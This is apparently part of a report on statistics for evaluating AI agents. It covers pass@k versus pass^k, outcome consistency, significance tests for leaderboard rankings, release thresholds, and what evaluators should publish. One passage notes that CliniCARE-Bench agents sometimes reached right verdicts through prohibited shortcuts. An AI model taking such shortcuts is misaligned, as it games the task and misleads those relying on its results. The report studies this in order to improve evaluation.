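For larger k, the average and variance no longer determine pass^k or pass@k, but the average still limits them. If an agent's average success rate is μ, its pass^k is lowest, at μ^k, when every case has the same success probability. It is highest, at μ, when the agent always or never succeeds on each case. For instance, with a per-run rate of 66.5% on Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 could have a pass^20 anywhere from 0.03% to 66.5%. For pass@k, equal probabilities give the highest value and all-or-nothing success gives the lowest.

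A higher average guarantees a higher pass^k only when the lead is large. An agent that averages 90% could have a pass^5 as low as 59%, so a rival that averages 60% could score higher on that measure.

The majority rule can also reverse a ranking by average success rate. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time on seven cases and always on the other three averages 58%, which is higher than an agent that succeeds 55% of the time on all ten. With a majority vote over five runs, the first agent scores 52% and the second 59%, because the vote lowers a 40% chance of passing a case to 32% and raises a 55% chance to 59%.

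Such reversals also happen with real agents. As an earlier section described, GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on Thinkingbox per run and second on pass^20.

### One model before and after fine-tuning

Milletarì and Kundu used Thinkingbox's 507 workflows to compare the model Qwen-3.8-27b with a version trained further with reinforcement learning. Average per-run success across the workflows rose from about 52% to 61%, but the 95% intervals for the differences in pass@5 and pass@20 include zero. The estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 rose, although Milletarì and Kundu don't claim that these gains are statistically significant.

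The fine-tuned model is therefore better on average and probably more repeatable, but not clearly better if one success is enough. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that training mainly made the model succeed more often on workflows it could already complete. That fits the figures, though an interval that includes zero doesn't rule out a modest gain in the number of workflows it can complete. Both versions failed 35 of the workflows on every run.

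The higher average also hides losses. Success rates rose on 291 workflows, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Some of the 126 declines are surely due to noise. If a workflow's success probability is 0.5 and training doesn't change it, a second set of 20 runs has fewer successes than the first about 44% of the time.

To separate real changes from noise, Milletarì and Kundu calculated a 95% interval for the change on each workflow. The interval excluded zero for 164 workflows, while chance alone would produce about 25. They don't report how many of the 164 were losses, which a company that depends on particular workflows would need to know.

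### An agent can be consistently wrong

An evaluator can also measure how well an agent's runs agree, regardless of whether they succeed or fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) include such a measure in the Princeton University study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known defects. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it.

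For each task, their outcome consistency is

(2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. The headline is the average over tasks. The formula is the same as 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), so it compares the variance between runs with 0.25, the largest variance that pass/fail results can have. Five runs can give these scores:

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
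| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

The ten-case example from earlier sections, with 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0 successes, has a consistency score of 0.52. Like pass^k, this measure depends on the number of runs. A task with a true success probability of 0.5 has a true consistency of 0, but its score averages 0.2 when calculated from five runs.

Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models, and the newest ones didn't reliably improve on both benchmarks. They also report that overall reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Besides outcome consistency, their overall score covers how well the agent handles faults and rewording, how accurate its stated confidence is, and how similar its actions and costs are between runs. Outcome consistency makes up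 only one ninth of that score, so the slow overall trend is weak evidence about whether agents are getting better at repeating a success.

The formula treats success and failure alike, so an agent that fails every run gets a perfect consistency score. If an agent improves from no successes to succeeding in four in five runs on every task, its accuracy rises from 0 to 80% and its outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.36. The study also finds that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more. A simpler explanation is that smaller models have more tasks they fail on every run, which the formula counts as consistent.

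*CliniCARE-Bench* separates consistently right cases from consistently wrong ones, which would help to decide between these explanations. In the ten-case example, 30% of the cases are consistently right and 10% are consistently wrong, so the runs agree on 40%. Agent B's runs agree on every case, but 40% of the cases are consistently wrong.

Pass/fail grades don't always distinguish consistent errors from inconsistent ones. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, an agent reviews a patient's record and answers a question with yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". If the right answer is yes, an agent that answers no three times is consistently wrong. An agent that answers no once and "lack of data" twice also fails all three times, but a doctor who repeated the question could notice that the answers disagree.

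A stricter pass criterion can also change a ranking, even under the same combining rule. The 16 systems in *CliniCARE-Bench* gave the right verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. When a right verdict counted only if the agent had taken no prohibited shortcut, scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the order of the systems changed. Changing the grader can change the ranking too. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first on a benchmark of web agents under human experts' grades, while GPT-4o ranked first under grades from the model GPT-4o-mini.

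### Whether the data support a ranking

If two agents attempted the same cases, an evaluator can compare them with McNemar's test. Here, b is now the number of cases that only the first agent passes, and c is the number that only the second agent passes. The difference is significant at the 5% level if the statistic, (b − c)²/(b + c), is greater than 3.84.

The published totals are sometimes enough to apply the test. On Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 runs on 241 workflows, GPT-6 Astra on 231 and GPT-5.4 on 128.

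- *Opus 5 and GPT-5.4.* The difference b − c is 113. The sum b + c is largest, at 369, if the two models passed entirely different workflows. Even then the statistic is 113²/369, or about 35, so the difference is significant however much the two sets overlap.
- *Opus 5 and Astra.* The difference is 10, so the statistic exceeds 3.84 only if b + c is at most 26. Opus 5 would have to pass at least 223 of the 231 workflows that Astra passed. Unless the overlap is that large, the data don't support ranking Opus 5 above Astra on pass^20.

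The choice of rule can also decide whether a difference is significant. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used two tests to see whether clearer instructions helped agents on OSWorld. They applied McNemar's test to the tasks on which all three runs succeeded, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the number of successes per task. The Wilcoxon test ignores tasks that didn't change, ranks the other changes by size, and adds up the ranks of the improvements, so a change from one success to two counts.

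| Model | Net gain in tasks solved on all three runs | Average gain in successes per task (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22 (significant) | 0.089 (not significant) |
| Kimi 2.5 | 9 (not significant) | 0.141 (significant) |

A researcher who used only the all-run rule would report that clearer instructions helped Claude but did not demonstrably help Kimi. A researcher who used only success counts would report the reverse. Both results can be true because clearer instructions can make an agent succeed at some tasks in every run without adding many successes overall.

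Leaderboards involve many comparisons at once, which makes it more likely that some apparent difference is due to chance. Huang examined the 45 pairs among the top ten submissions on SWE-bench Verified, giving equal weight to each of the 12 code repositories the issues come from. For 39 pairs, the gap was below two points or its 95% interval included zero. Huang counted five pairs as having a stable winner, but no pair showed a clear difference after adjustment for the 45 comparisons. These rankings use ordinary success rates, and pass^k rankings can be even less certain because the all-run rule often increases the error, as it did in the ten-case example.

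McNemar's test and similar methods assume that the cases are independent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated eight equally good agents on 400 tasks from 40 repositories. An analysis that treated all the tasks as independent found at least one false difference in 18.8% of the simulations, compared with the usual target of 5% or less.

The same paper proposes publishing a range of ranks instead of a single rank. An agent's best possible rank is one more than the number of agents demonstrably better than it, and its worst is the total number of agents minus the number demonstrably worse. If X is one of five agents, with one demonstrably better and two demonstrably worse, it ranks second or third. Many such ranges would be wide, since *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that the order of many neighbouring models was close to random.

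Scoring different rows of a leaderboard by different rules can create a much larger error than any of these. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, counting a task as passed if at least one of four attempts succeeded raised the scores of the four systems that Huang compared by 17.7 to 20.4 points. Because the increases differ by less than three points, switching all four systems to that rule could reorder only systems that were already within three points of each other. But a developer who compared its own best-of-four score with a rival's average would appear to lead by almost 20 points even if the two agents were equally good.

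### Thresholds for release

A company might require an agent to score at least 80% before release. For an agent that succeeds on each run with probability 0.9 on every case, the decision depends on what the 80% refers to:

| Rule | Expected score | At least 80%? |
|---|---|---|
| Per-run mean | 90% | Yes |
| Majority of five | 99% | Yes |
| All of two | 81% | Yes |
| All of three | 73% | No |
| All of five | 59% | No |

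Under the all-run rule, adding a third run can turn a pass into a failure. An agent that does equally well on every case needs a per-run success probability of about 0.96 to reach 80% with five runs, and about 0.99 with twenty. The requirement should therefore state the rule and the number of runs (k) as well as the percentage.

LayerLens' *The test your agent never took* reports two runs of Qwen3.7 Max on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The model scored 70.6% on one run and 72.8% on the other. It passed 66.4% of the issues both times and 77% at least once. If release required 70%, the model would qualify on either run's score or their average, but not under a rule that counts an issue as passed only when both runs passed it. If release required 75%, it would qualify only under a rule that counts an issue as passed when at least one run passed it.

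The rule doesn't always affect the release decision. In Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a test of 18 models on office tasks, no model reached 70% under any rule. A company that required 80% would reject all of them whichever rule it used.

When the rules give different verdicts, an evaluator who chooses the rule after seeing the results can choose the verdict. In the ten-case example, the agent fails a 70% release threshold under the per-run mean but passes it under the majority rule. The same problem affects comparisons between agents. If two agents are equally good and the evaluator tests the difference under three rules, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive can be as high as 15%.

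The usual remedy is to choose the rule in advance. CAR-bench, a benchmark competition, tells entrants that pass^3 is its main score, and it shows the single-run score for comparison. *Terminal Bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, a LessWrong reanalysis of Terminal-Bench, fixed its statistical choices before looking at the results and found the top two agents statistically tied.

A rule chosen in advance can still be inappropriate. A developer may know from earlier tests that an agent is repeatable but often fails, and choose pass^k for that reason. The company that will use the agent is better placed to choose, because it knows whether someone will check the results and how serious a failure would be. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that unpredictable failures on one task in ten may be tolerable in an assistant whose work a person reviews, but not in an agent that acts alone.

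They also suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to full use. An agent that always fails would meet a minimum for outcome consistency, so a minimum success rate is also needed. A minimum pass^k sets both requirements at once.

Requiring that no case gets worse would block many good new versions of an existing agent. Even if the new version is identical to the old one, a test with ten cases at p = 0.5, each run 20 times per version, has only a 0.3% chance of showing no decline on any case. A more practical rule is to investigate declines too large to be chance, and to set stricter limits for the cases that matter most.

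### What to publish

For an evaluation with the same number of runs per case, one small table lets a reader calculate the headline under every rule in this report. For the ten-case example, it is:

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The last column gives the all-run score of 3/10, and the last three columns add up to the majority score of 7/10. Multiplying each number of successes by its number of cases and adding the products gives 32 successes in 50 runs. A reader can also calculate pass@k and pass^k for any k up to five, along with standard errors if the cases are independent.

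The report also needs to state:

- the number of runs per case, n, and the value of k if it is smaller
- the combining rule, and whether the evaluator chose it before seeing the results
- how many runs and cases the evaluator excluded, repeated or counted as failures, and why
- an interval for the headline, and whether it applies to these cases only or to similar tasks too.

If exclusions leave some cases with fewer runs, the table needs a separate row for each number of runs, because otherwise four successes in four runs would look the same as four successes in five.

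Success counts aren't enough to compare two agents, as the uncertain ranking of Opus 5 and Astra shows. For McNemar's test, a reader needs to know which cases each agent passed. The evaluator can provide this in a file with one line per run, giving the case, the result and the reason for any exclusion. For Thinkingbox, that would be 10,140 lines per model. A reader can also use the file to group related cases.

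*APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks with eight runs per task, reports pass@k and pass^k for every k from one to eight, with 95% intervals from resampling whole tasks. Its main score is the share of grading criteria met, averaged over three of the eight runs. A fixed rule based on the order of ID strings selects the three runs, so nobody can pick the best ones. Averaging all eight would have given a more precise score.

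Bjarnason and colleagues at KTH in Stockholm recommend estimating the per-run success rate from several independent runs and calculating in advance how many runs are needed to detect the expected improvement. They present pass@k and pass^k as optimistic and pessimistic bounds. Milletarì and Kundu of Microsoft recommend reporting the mean, pass@k and pass^k together, with uncertainty estimates and enough detail on individual cases to reveal any that got worse.

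The KTH advice is more useful for planning an evaluation, and the Microsoft advice for reporting one. Neither covers excluded runs, although excluding two runs changed the all-run headline result in the ten-case example by 20 points.
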